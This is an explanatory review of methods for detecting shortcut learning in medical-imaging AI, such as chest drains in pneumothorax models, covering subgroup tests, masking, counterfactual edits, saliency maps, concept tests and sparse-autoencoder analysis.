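A great advantage of external validation is that testers don't need to suspect a particular shortcut. They need only the software and reliably labelled images from other sites. But, as the formula shows, external validation can miss a clue that hospitals share.

The networks trained to detect COVID-19 on X-rays may have used such a clue. DeGrave (2024), in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, points out that men made up a larger share of the positive cases than of the negative ones in both datasets used for training and testing. Networks of the same design could identify a patient's sex with an AUC of about 0.95 or higher, even on unfamiliar data. If a COVID-19 network raised its score for men, some of the advantage this gave it would therefore have remained at the new hospitals. DeGrave did not prove that the networks did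 this, but an external test could not have ruled it out.

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained pneumothorax models on CheXpert, a public collection from Stanford. They tested the models on other CheXpert images and on NIH images, scoring patients with and without chest drains separately. With 24,000 training images, the AUC for patients with drains was 0.85 on CheXpert and 0.81 on NIH. For patients without drains, it fell from 0.77 on CheXpert to 0.66 on NIH. An external test in which nearly all the positive cases had drains would have missed most of this drop.

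Subgroup analysis also needs no access to the model beyond its outputs, but someone must name the suspected shortcut and every test image needs a label for it. Those labels can be easy to get. Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled the drains in CheXpert images for Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, stopping when they had 300 pneumothorax images with a drain. Other researchers train a second network to supply the labels, which makes them less accurate. The drain classifier in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had an AUC of 0.84 on a test of only 60 images, so the researchers kept only roughly the top and bottom tenths of its predictions.

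Measuring and reducing a shortcut has become fairly easy once someone has named it. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026), a clinician told an AI coding agent that drains might mislead a pneumothorax model. The NIH training images had no drain labels, so the agent proposed building a drain detector from a small public dataset. It then used the detector's labels to train a pneumothorax model that relied less on drains. In all five test groups, this model had a higher AUC for patients without drains than a model built without the clinician's advice. On images from Nagoya in Japan, the AUC was 0.898, compared with 0.701 for the other model.

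Naming the shortcut can be much harder. A radiologist can see a drain in an image, but few would think to split hip-fracture test results by scanner model. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts, cites earlier work in which the scanner model strongly predicted the fracture label.

Small groups are another limitation. Forty undrained patients are enough to expose a model that detects only drains, because if it misses all 40, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs only from 0% to about 9%. A partial shortcut is harder to detect. Suppose a model finds 144 of 160 drained collapses (90%) and 30 of 40 undrained ones (75%). The gap is 15 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29. Groups in public datasets can be far smaller. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, one group of pneumothorax patients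 with drains had four members.

Collapses without a drain also tend to be smaller, so testers should split the negative cases by drain as well. In the worked example, the drain detector flags all 40 patients who have a drain but no collapse, and none of the 760 who have neither. Severity cannot explain this difference, because none of these patients has a collapse.

### Hiding the anatomy

Testers who don't suspect a particular shortcut can cover the part of the image that should matter and see whether the model still works. A pneumothorax model that does well with the lungs blacked out must be using something else. DeGrave's dissertation describes an earlier study of this kind, in which COVID-19 models still performed well when given only the borders of the X-rays.

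*Mask of truth* (2024) uses masking to look for shortcuts in models that detect five chest conditions, including pneumothorax, and the eye disease glaucoma. The researchers trained and tested the chest models on images with the lungs hidden and on images showing only the lungs. For glaucoma, they hid or isolated the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. They also enlarged the masks in steps, presumably because an exact mask still reveals the shape of the anatomy it hides.

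The test requires a way to run the model and an outline of the anatomy in each image, which software can often draw. Interpreting the result takes more care. If researchers retrain a model on masked images and it succeeds, the data contain clues outside the lungs, but the original model may not use them. Researchers can instead run the original model on masked images, but a large black shape is unlike anything in its training data, so its output may change for that reason alone.

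The test could give false reassurance about chest drains. Much of a drain lies over the lung, so a mask that hides the lungs also hides most of the drain. The score of a model that relies on drains would then fall towards chance, just as it would for a model that reads lungs.

### Adding or removing a suspect

Editing an image gives direct evidence about cause, because the patient stays the same while the suspected feature changes. The experiments with ink and scale bars on skin-lesion software worked this way, as did those that swapped markers on COVID-19 X-rays. A tester needs suitable images and permission to run the finished product, but not access to its weights. The test also works when every available test set shares the confounder, because it compares each edited image with its original.

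The tester must still choose what to edit, and testing one edit doesn't rule out other shortcuts. DeGrave and his co-authors cropped X-rays to the central 75% to remove the text markers, then retrained the COVID-19 networks. Performance on unfamiliar data did not improve. Since several other experiments had suggested that the networks used the markers, they conclude that the networks probably had many redundant clues and could use another when one was removed.

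Adding a chest drain to an X-ray is harder than pasting a ruler into a photograph, because a convincing drain must pass through the chest wall and cast the right shadow. Researchers increasingly use generative models for such edits, producing counterfactual images that show how the same patient might have looked if one thing had been different. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, built a generator that can change the X-ray view, the patient's apparent age or sex, signs of fluid around the lungs, or the presence of a medical device. They report that its images can reveal shortcuts in a classifier and help to reduce them.

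It is hard to make the generator change only one thing. When Xing and colleagues asked for a different X-ray view, a separate classifier recognised the new view in 99.6% of the images but recovered the original fluid status in only 72.6%, though some of those mismatches may be the classifier's mistakes. *RoentMod*, which adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray, has a similar problem. Two radiology readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, although they saw no real images for comparison. But for most of the other requested conditions, an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images. If a model's score for an enlarged heart rises after someone adds a lung mass, the model may be using the mass as a shortcut, or it may be correctly detecting a heart that the edit also enlarged.

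### Varying what the model encodes

A model might do worse on older patients because it uses age as a shortcut or because their disease is harder to see. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) try to separate these explanations by training many versions of a model that carry different amounts of information about an attribute such as age. If the model uses age as a shortcut, its unfairness should rise and fall with the amount of age information it carries.

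Their main experiment was on effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in NIH X-rays. They gave the network two outputs, for effusion and age, which shared most of their layers. During training, they multiplied the age output's adjustments to the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes those layers carry more information about age, and a negative one removes it. They did five training runs for each of 25 factors, which produced 125 models.

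Brown and colleagues measured the age information in each model by freezing its shared layers, training a simple age predictor on top, and recording the predictor's average error. A network built to predict age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, and guessing the average age for everyone was wrong by 13.6. An ordinary effusion model fell between them at 11.9, so it had learned something about age without being trained to. They then measured unfairness as how much each model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate changed with the patient's age, and correlated it with the age error. A negative correlation means that models with less age information are fairer, which they treat as the sign of a shortcut.

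In the original data, patients with an effusion were about three years older on average, and the correlation was weak (−0.22). When the researchers removed images to widen the age gap to 11.2 years, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they removed images to close the gap, the correlation was 0.12, not significantly different from zero. A working test should give this pattern, because widening the gap made the shortcut more useful and closing the gap removed it.

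The same experiment shows why it is not enough to measure how much age information a model carries. Brown and colleagues compared models that carried similar amounts, with age errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. Performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the models trained on the balanced data, and by 47% in the models trained on the biased data.

Brown and colleagues also examined two models in which they had not planted a shortcut. In a model for enlarged hearts, unfairness between Black and White patients rose with the amount of information the model encoded about race (a correlation of 0.47), and some versions were fairer without being less accurate. A skin-disease model was worse at recognising acne in older patients and encoded a lot of information about age, but changing the amount of that information had no significant effect on fairness. They conclude that something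 other than a shortcut was probably responsible. This conclusion is uncertain, because the acne correlation of −0.18 narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, while the correlation of −0.22 in the original effusion data narrowly passed it.

Shortcut testing requires a specific attribute to test, labels for it, and the company's training data and methods, so in practice only the manufacturer could do it. For chest drains, the manufacturer would train versions of the model that encode more or less information about drains, then check whether the performance gap between patients with and without drains changed. The method can detect a shortcut but does not measure its strength. It also tests the way the model was trained, using similar models instead of the product itself.

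### An audit that did not start with a suspect

The tests described so far can identify a particular shortcut only if someone thinks of it first. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues started instead from the output they wanted from a skin-cancer classifier. They had a generative model alter a photograph until the classifier produced that output, then asked dermatologists what had changed.

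They audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection were smartphone apps for the public. ModelDerm was an academic model, and a later version had received approval in Europe. DeepDerm was a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, and the fifth was modelled on the winner of a 2020 competition. None performed satisfactorily on the only image collection known to be absent from all their training data.

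For each classifier, the researchers trained generators to redraw photographs of skin lesions. A redrawn image had to look realistic, move the classifier's score into a chosen range, and stay close enough to the original for the generator to reverse the change. The generators turned each photograph into a pair of images, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant. An earlier version of the technique could also alter features that had no effect on the classifier, so the researchers changed the training to discourage this.

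The researchers discarded pairs with visible defects and pairs that did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold. This left 192 original photographs, 100 taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument) and 92 with ordinary cameras. With one pair per photograph for each of the five classifiers, there were 960 pairs. Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently, in random order and without knowing which image the classifier had called malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. After the first 100 pairs, they could choose from a menu of these descriptions or add new ones.

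All five classifiers used signs that dermatologists use. The dermatologists noted darker pigment in the lesion in most pairs, more often than any other difference. Several classifiers also responded to irregular pigment patterns or to the number of colours. On dermatoscope images, which were absent from its training, ModelDerm instead treated darker pigment as a sign that the lesion was benign.

The dermatologists also found differences with no clear medical meaning. Hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and the pinkness of the whole picture affected some of the classifiers, though not always in the same direction. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school that pinkness could come from lighting or colour balance, and called such influences "spurious associations that we would not want influencing a model's decision-making" (Allen School's *More than skin deep*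 (2024)).

The researchers checked the finding about pinkness without a generator. They shifted the colours of 20,260 dermatoscope images by a fixed formula and recorded each classifier's response. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, which matched the results from the generated pairs. This is good evidence for pinkness, but the researchers had no reliable way to change most of the other features separately, so those findings depend more heavily on the generators.

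The audit took considerable work. Each of the ten generators needed between a week and a month on one graphics processor, and the dermatologists took about half an hour for every 20 pairs, or roughly 24 hours each. The researchers also needed the classifiers' weights, because a generator learns by calculating how each change to the image would affect the score. They extracted the two apps' weights from the installation files, but the developers of some other prominent models refused to share theirs. A regulator could require developers to give access. The approach is spreading to other types of image, and *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* describes a version for slides of tumour tissue.

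If a pneumothorax model relied on drains, an audit like this would probably produce pairs of images in which a drain appeared or disappeared, and a radiologist would notice. The audit would be less useful for a shortcut that people cannot see or describe, such as a faint pattern left by a particular scanner. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that their results provide little evidence about features that rarely appear in the photographs. They also could not always separate causes that look alike. Malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, which could mean that the classifiers responded to skin tone, lighting or both. How often the dermatologists noted a feature is only a rough guide to how strongly it affects the score.

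Evidence about internals would have to improve on these tests to justify its cost. Finding a feature that represents chest drains inside a pneumothorax model would add little if the company had already tested the model on enough patients without drains. Evidence about internals could add much more if it revealed a shortcut that nobody had named, that all the test hospitals shared and that experts could not see in the images. DeGrave and colleagues more modestly recommend that regulators scrutinise the test data more closely, including whether performance holds up across different cameras, lighting conditions and skin tones.

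## Do saliency maps, concept tests and interpretable designs reveal shortcuts?

Saliency maps and concept tests can help confirm a visible shortcut someone already suspects, but they are much less reliable at finding one nobody has thought of. Some saliency maps highlight a conspicuous object whether or not the model relies on it. Interpretable designs let people inspect more of the model, but each still contains an opaque network that can learn its own shortcut.

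### How a heat map is made

If S is a network's score for a diagnosis such as pneumothorax, the simplest saliency map gives each pixel x_i the gradient

E_i = ∂S/∂x_i

which is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets brighter. The gradient describes only tiny changes. If a chest drain has already pushed the score about as high as it will go, making the tube slightly brighter may change nothing, and the map will be faint there even though removing the tube would change the diagnosis. A method called integrated gradients reduces this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

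Grad-CAM, one of the commonest methods in radiology, works deeper inside the network. The last convolutional layer (a layer that scans for learned patterns across the image) produces a stack of coarse grids. Each grid A^k records how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over the Z cells of each grid to get a weight, then adds up the weighted grids:

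α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂S/∂A^k_ij

M_ij = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k_ij)

Software then stretches the result, M, over the original image as a heat map.

Because the second formula adds up the contributions of different patterns, a map shows where the evidence is but not what it consists of. Suppose one cell covers both a drain and the edge of a collapsed lung. One pattern responds to the drain with an activity of 1, and another responds to the lung edge with an activity of 3. A model with weights of 0.5 for drains and 0.1 for lung edges gives the cell a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8. A model that weights both at 0.2 gives it the same value, 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.8. The cell therefore has the same colour in both maps, even though the drain supplies more than 60% of the first model's evidence there and 25% of the second's.

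### Do the maps depend on what the model learned?

A saliency map that explains a trained model should change when the model's weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* on Inception v3, which classifies photographs. They randomized its weights in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back until nothing learned remained. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same map from the randomized network as from the trained one. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer resembled the original.

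In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks performed no better than chance on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. The researchers point out that an ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, produces very similar pictures. An analyst who sees a crisp outline of a lung may therefore be looking at the edges in the X-ray and learning nothing about the network.

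The checks don't settle whether a method is reliable. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When it used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, both ordinary and guided backpropagation passed. Passing also doesn't prove that a map is faithful, since nobody knows what the correct map would be. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the original check to a transformer, a newer type of network, modified to show what each image patch contributes. Its maps changed a lot when the weights did, which rules out one kind of failure but doesn't show that they would expose a shortcut.

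A more direct test compares maps from a model that learned a shortcut with maps from one that didn't. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 4,800 pictures of each. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, so it didn't help tell them apart, and in a third it was absent. The network trained on the first version clearly used the watermark. Its AUC was 0.92 on new pictures with the same pattern but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

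Clark and colleagues then made maps with five methods and measured the importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole picture. For every network, it was about twice the average when the watermark was present and about average when it was not. The presence of the watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure. The difference in training between the network that had learned the shortcut and the one trained on evenly spread watermarks explained only 2% to 3%. The measure was highest for networks trained without watermarks.

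The maps partly reflected how the computer stored the pictures. The researchers kept the pictures the same but reversed the code for brightness, so that dark pixels had the high numbers. Two of the methods then gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without the watermark.

Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, and they discarded the signs of the values, which might have helped to tell the networks apart. Their networks classified pets rather than X-rays. Still, a map that highlights a watermark is weak evidence of a shortcut if a network that ignores watermarks produces nearly the same map. The same could be true of a chest drain, which is a bright object with sharp edges.

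### Do the maps mark the right place?

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with radiologists. They trained sets of 30 networks on CheXpert and made maps for ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the standard, and three others outlined them too, to show how well people agree. The researchers scored the maps by overlap, which is the area a map shared with the standard outline divided by the total area the two covered, and by hit rate, which is the share of images in which the map's highest point fell inside the outline. They scored only images in which the network had correctly detected the finding.

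Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven saliency methods, but on average its overlap with the standard was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. On two findings that cloud areas of the lung, it overlapped with the standard more closely than the radiologists did.

The networks detected support devices, a category that includes tubes, lines and pacemakers, very well, with an AUC of 0.969. Radiologists marked a point on the device in more than 90% of images, but the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on it in only 36%. This matters most for chest drains, because a reviewer checking whether a pneumothorax model relies on them could easily find the map's brightest spot somewhere else even if it does.

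One cause is probably that the maps are coarse. Saporta and colleagues' Grad-CAM grids were 14 by 14 cells, stretched over images about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square of chest roughly 3 centimetres across. A drain is usually less than a centimetre wide, so any cell that contains one also contains a good deal of lung.

A bad match can also mean that the map is accurate and the model is using the wrong part of the image, which is the fault a reviewer is looking for. Saporta and colleagues explain that their benchmark cannot distinguish this case from a sound model with a misleading map. They call the latter a "nightmare scenario" because a reviewer might reject a good product.

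Using several methods doesn't remove the ambiguity. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, methods disagree more often than clinicians expect, partly because they define importance differently. The review warns against choosing the map that fits one's own view of the case and recommends going back to the validation data when the disagreement is large.

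### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

The experiments so far used objects that the researchers had in mind from the start. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would alert an engineer who did not suspect a particular shortcut. They planted shortcuts in three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with the same answer. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images switched the model's answer to the one paired with the shortcut more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

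For the hand X-rays, the researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, using a scale on which 1 means identical and 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate similarity. Maps from the model that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, so an engineer who suspected the tag would probably see it highlighted. But maps from the sound model scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the same images. As in Clark and colleagues' experiment, the maps highlighted the object even when the model did not use it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no outline to highlight.

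Adebayo and colleagues also made maps for X-rays without the tag, to represent an engineer who doesn't know what to include. They conclude that these maps would not reveal the shortcut. The maps from the two models did differ noticeably with three of the four methods, but an engineer who has only the finished model has no sound version to compare it with. A pneumothorax reviewer would have an easier task, since most X-rays of collapsed lungs already show a drain. The reviewer would mainly struggle to decide whether a highlighted drain meant anything.

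The researchers then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and asked how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a shortcut and participants had not been told about possible shortcuts, the median answer was 4 for those who saw only its predictions and 3 for those who also saw an explanation, which was more cautious but still not a rejection. Among participants who had been told, only those who saw a concept test rejected the classifier, with a median of 2, while the median for those who saw saliency maps stayed at 3.

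*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more positive. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" at detecting unknown shortcuts, and the paper proposes a common scale for measuring how well different kinds of explanation do this. The two positions are compatible, because an explanation can contain information about a shortcut that a person looking at it misses.

### Sorting many maps at once

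Saliency maps have led researchers to shortcuts, including the text markers in the COVID-19 models and the side markers that Zech and colleagues found, which Wang and colleagues cite as an example of a useful audit. But someone has to notice the pattern, and *RoentMod* objects that this requires experts to review large sets of maps by hand. A few maps without suspicious spots offer little reassurance, because a model may use a shortcut only in the images that contain it.

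Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, developed a way to sort the maps automatically, called spectral relevance analysis or SpRAy. Their title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. The analyst first makes a map for every image in a class and shrinks the maps to a manageable size. A program then links each pair of maps, h_i and h_j, with a strength such as

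w_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²)

which is close to 1 for similar maps and close to 0 for very different ones (σ sets how quickly it falls). It looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. A large gap in the eigenvalues, numbers calculated from the table of links, suggests how many groups there are. Finally, a person looks at each group and decides whether its members share a medical sign or an accident of the data.

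*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) demonstrates the method on handwritten zeros, half of which the researchers had coloured red. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends it to larger collections by plotting the maps as points on a two-dimensional chart, so that an analyst can see the groups. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) uses it to study brain-scan classifiers. Skull-stripping software removes everything but the brain from a scan. Because this step is routine, a reviewer might not suspect it of introducing shortcuts.

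The best-known discovery of Lapuschkin and colleagues was a classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues used watermarks in their own experiment to challenge this example, since the saliency map might have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier didn't rely on it. But Lapuschkin and colleagues also pasted the watermark onto a picture of a car, and the classifier called it a horse. This edit confirmed that the classifier used the watermark, which the map had only suggested.

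Sorting saliency maps into groups works best when the shortcut is in the same place in every image, like a watermark in a corner. Two chest drains that enter at different heights could produce quite different maps and end up in separate groups. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) avoids this problem by dividing each image into parts and adding up the importance of each kind of part across the collection. In tests on everyday photographs, the method detected shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images. A hospital would need software that could outline drains, so someone would again have to think of drains first.

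Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, compare saliency maps from three models to help detect shortcuts that people cannot see. The first is the model under audit, the second is trained for the same task on balanced data, and the third predicts an attribute such as the patient's sex. For each model, they rank image regions by average importance. If the audited model's ranking is closer to the sex predictor's than the balanced model's ranking is, the audited model may be using sex as a shortcut. On chest X-rays and brain scans, the measure rose and fell with the strength of the link between attribute and label that they had built into the training data. The method requires a suspected attribute, labels for it and enough data to train two more models, and the evidence it produces is only a correlation between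 rankings.

### Concept tests

TCAV, the concept test described earlier, measures whether more of a named concept would raise the model's score. It did better than saliency maps in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with planted shortcuts. When they tested for the tag or the stripes by name, TCAV distinguished the models that relied on them from the sound ones, and it gave fewer false alarms. It performed poorly on the blurred background even when they tested for it.

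The need to name each concept in advance was a serious limitation. When Adebayo and colleagues tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist had labeled, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for the model that relied on the hospital tag did not differ significantly from those for the sound model. Nothing in the list of medical concepts indicated that one was missing. Adebayo and colleagues also tried a technique that cuts images into segments and proposes the segments as concepts, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images.

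A concept test can mislead even when the concept is correctly named. In an Oxford thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) identifies three causes. The direction that represents a concept in one layer of the network may have no exact equivalent in another, so the result can depend on the layer. The direction may also depend on where the concept appeared in the example images. It may be entangled with another concept if the two usually occur together.

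Entanglement is a serious risk with chest drains. In the worked example of 1,000 X-rays, 160 of the 200 patients with a drain had a collapsed lung, which is 80%, compared with 20% of all patients. A classifier that learns to separate X-rays with drains from random ones could therefore rely partly on the collapse. The "drain" direction would then point partly towards "collapse", and a model that examined only the lungs could appear to depend on drains. An analyst can reduce this problem by choosing both sets of images from patients with a collapsed lung. Nicolson recommends checking how much related concepts overlap, and shows with a melanoma classifier how the three properties affect the results.

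Nicolson's own method, TextCAVs, needs no example images. It uses a second model, trained to match pictures with text, to translate a written phrase such as "chest tube" into a direction inside the model under test. Engineers can use it to debug a chest X-ray classifier, and because each new concept takes only a few words to specify, they could test a long list of them. A longer list is more likely to include the shortcut, provided people have a name for the shortcut and the second model can recognise it.

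### Building the concepts in

Some designers require the model to use named concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first scores the image for each concept on a list, and a second, usually simpler, stage calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. For a collapsed lung, the list might include a visible lung edge and an absence of blood vessels beyond it, but not drains. IDx-DR's lesion detectors work similarly.

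The restriction need not make the model less accurate. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which introduced the name, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis on knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The models' typical (root-mean-square) error was about 0.42 of a grade, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On photographs of birds, the bottleneck models were somewhat less accurate than an ordinary network. But when the researchers changed the backgrounds that had gone with each species in training, the bottleneck models were wrong about half the time, compared with 63% for the ordinary network, so the bottleneck had weakened the shortcut without removing it.

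A shortcut can pass through the bottleneck in two ways. The first stage is an ordinary network, so it may learn to score "visible lung edge" highly whenever it detects a drain. The scores can also carry information unrelated to their concepts, a problem known as leakage. Scores are usually numbers between 0 and 1, and if both stages train together, the first can encode this information in small differences, such as 0.91 instead of 0.94.

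In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues predicted whether handwritten digits were odd or even from a model's scores for two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The concepts should have been useless for digits that were neither, yet the predictions were clearly better than guessing because the scores leaked other information about the image. A reviewer would therefore be mistaken to accept the named concepts as a full account of such a model. Rounding each score to yes or no blocks much of the leakage, but it can reduce accuracy if the list of concepts leaves out something useful.

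Prototype models explain a decision by pointing to similar examples. During training, the network stores image patches, called prototypes, for each diagnosis. It compares a new image with these patches and bases its score on the similarities, so it can show a radiologist which part of the X-ray resembled which stored patch. *XProtoNet* (2021) reached an average AUC of 0.822 on the NIH chest X-rays, competitive with the opaque networks of the time.

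If a pneumothorax model had stored a patch showing a drain, a reviewer might recognise the shortcut immediately without having suspected it, which is an advantage over concept tests. But a patch that shows both a drain and a lung edge is as ambiguous as a bright spot on a heat map, because the network calculates similarity from its own internal features. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that image compression or noise invisible to people could change which patches a prototype network treated as alike.

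Nicolson tested a prototype model with sonographers who were estimating fetal age from ultrasound images. Explanations lowered their trust and performance when the model's reasoning didn't match their own. Such a mismatch might be what a reviewer wants to find, but it can also lead people to reject a correct answer.

### Clinicians shown a biased model

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment on whether explanations protect patients from a biased model. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist, a publication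 for hospital doctors, reports that 226 participants saw the AI's predictions with a heat map and 231 saw the predictions alone.

Each participant assessed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith describe one such model in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. It gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. The table shows the change in diagnostic accuracy from the clinicians' 73% without AI.

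| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only 2.2 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, not a significant improvement. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the problem because the maps highlighted only areas unrelated to the disease. This is strong evidence against relying on bedside heat maps as a safeguard, though the participants were answering an online survey, not treating patients.

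The study implies much less about trained reviewers. A clinician who sees three biased predictions mixed with three sound ones has little chance to notice that the maps always highlight bone in older patients. A reviewer could examine hundreds of maps, compare them by age and test the suspicion on edited images. The reviewer would also be judging the model, whereas the clinicians had to diagnose a patient and could treat the map as secondary.

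But expertise may not be enough. Many participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study had trained models themselves, and their task was to judge a model's reliability, which is closer to a reviewer's job. They still rejected the faulty classifier only when they knew about possible shortcuts and had a concept test. Neither study gave people the time, data or permission to experiment that a regulator could provide. A fairer trial would give reviewers complete files on several products, some with planted shortcuts, and count how many faulty products they caught with and without the explanations.

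## Does examining a model's internal features and circuits reveal shortcuts?

Examining a vision model's internal activity can reveal a shortcut, but researchers have mostly shown this with shortcuts they had planted or already knew about. The clearest discoveries of unexpected shortcuts come from a classifier of everyday photographs. In medical models, researchers have found internal features for chest drains, rulers and scanners. Switching off such features in a trained model has done little to make it more reliable on new images, and retraining has worked better.

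### Following a drain feature step by step

Suppose a reviewer has a pneumothorax model and full access to its weights. She first runs many X-rays through the model and records the activity at one layer, which gives a list of numbers, x, for each image or image patch. The list has 768 numbers in RAD-DINO, the chest X-ray network that Fel and colleagues used for their experiment with planted drains.

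She can't just look for a single neuron that stands for drains. Networks fit in more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, so a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. Khosravi gives the example of a neuron that responds to both a collapsed lung and fluid around the lung.

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a small network that turns x into a much longer list of features, h, and then rebuilds x from them:

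h = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |h_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is large if the features leave out something the model represents. The second grows with the total activity of the features, which favors describing each image with only a few of them. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the most active features. Fel and colleagues used 12,288 features and allowed 64 to be active at a time.

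The loss has no term for drains, so the reviewer has to find out what each feature responds to, usually by looking at the images that activate it most. If the top images for one feature all show a tube crossing the chest, she labels it "drain". A language model can label thousands of features this way. The label is still a guess, because the feature might also respond to the wires of a heart monitor, so she should check it on images in which a radiologist has marked the drains.

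Next she traces which features affect the output. In the simplest case, the model's last stage multiplies each number in x by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The drain feature then contributes its activity times a fixed factor. If its activity is 5 in one patient's X-ray and the factor is 0.6, it adds 3 points to the score. When many layers lie between the feature and the score, the contribution is no longer a simple product, and researchers estimate it with attribution patching. Cirillo and colleagues give the formula

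ΔM = ∂M/∂f(x) · (f(x̃) − f(x))

where M is the score, f(x) is a component's activity for the original X-ray, and f(x̃) is its activity for a second image, here the same X-ray without the drain. The method needs only two runs of the model and one calculation of gradients, however many components there are. But it assumes that the score changes in a straight line, so it can underestimate a feature that has already pushed the score close to its limit. It is best used to pick candidates for a real experiment.

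In that experiment, the reviewer sets the drain feature to zero and runs the rest of the model. Suppose the patient's score was 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. Without the drain's 3 points, the score falls to −1, or 27%, so for this patient the diagnosis depended on the drain. She repeats the test on many patients and, as a control, sets some unrelated features to zero. She also has to compare the results with the score from the rebuilt activity x̂ instead of the original x, since the imperfect reconstruction may itself shift the score.

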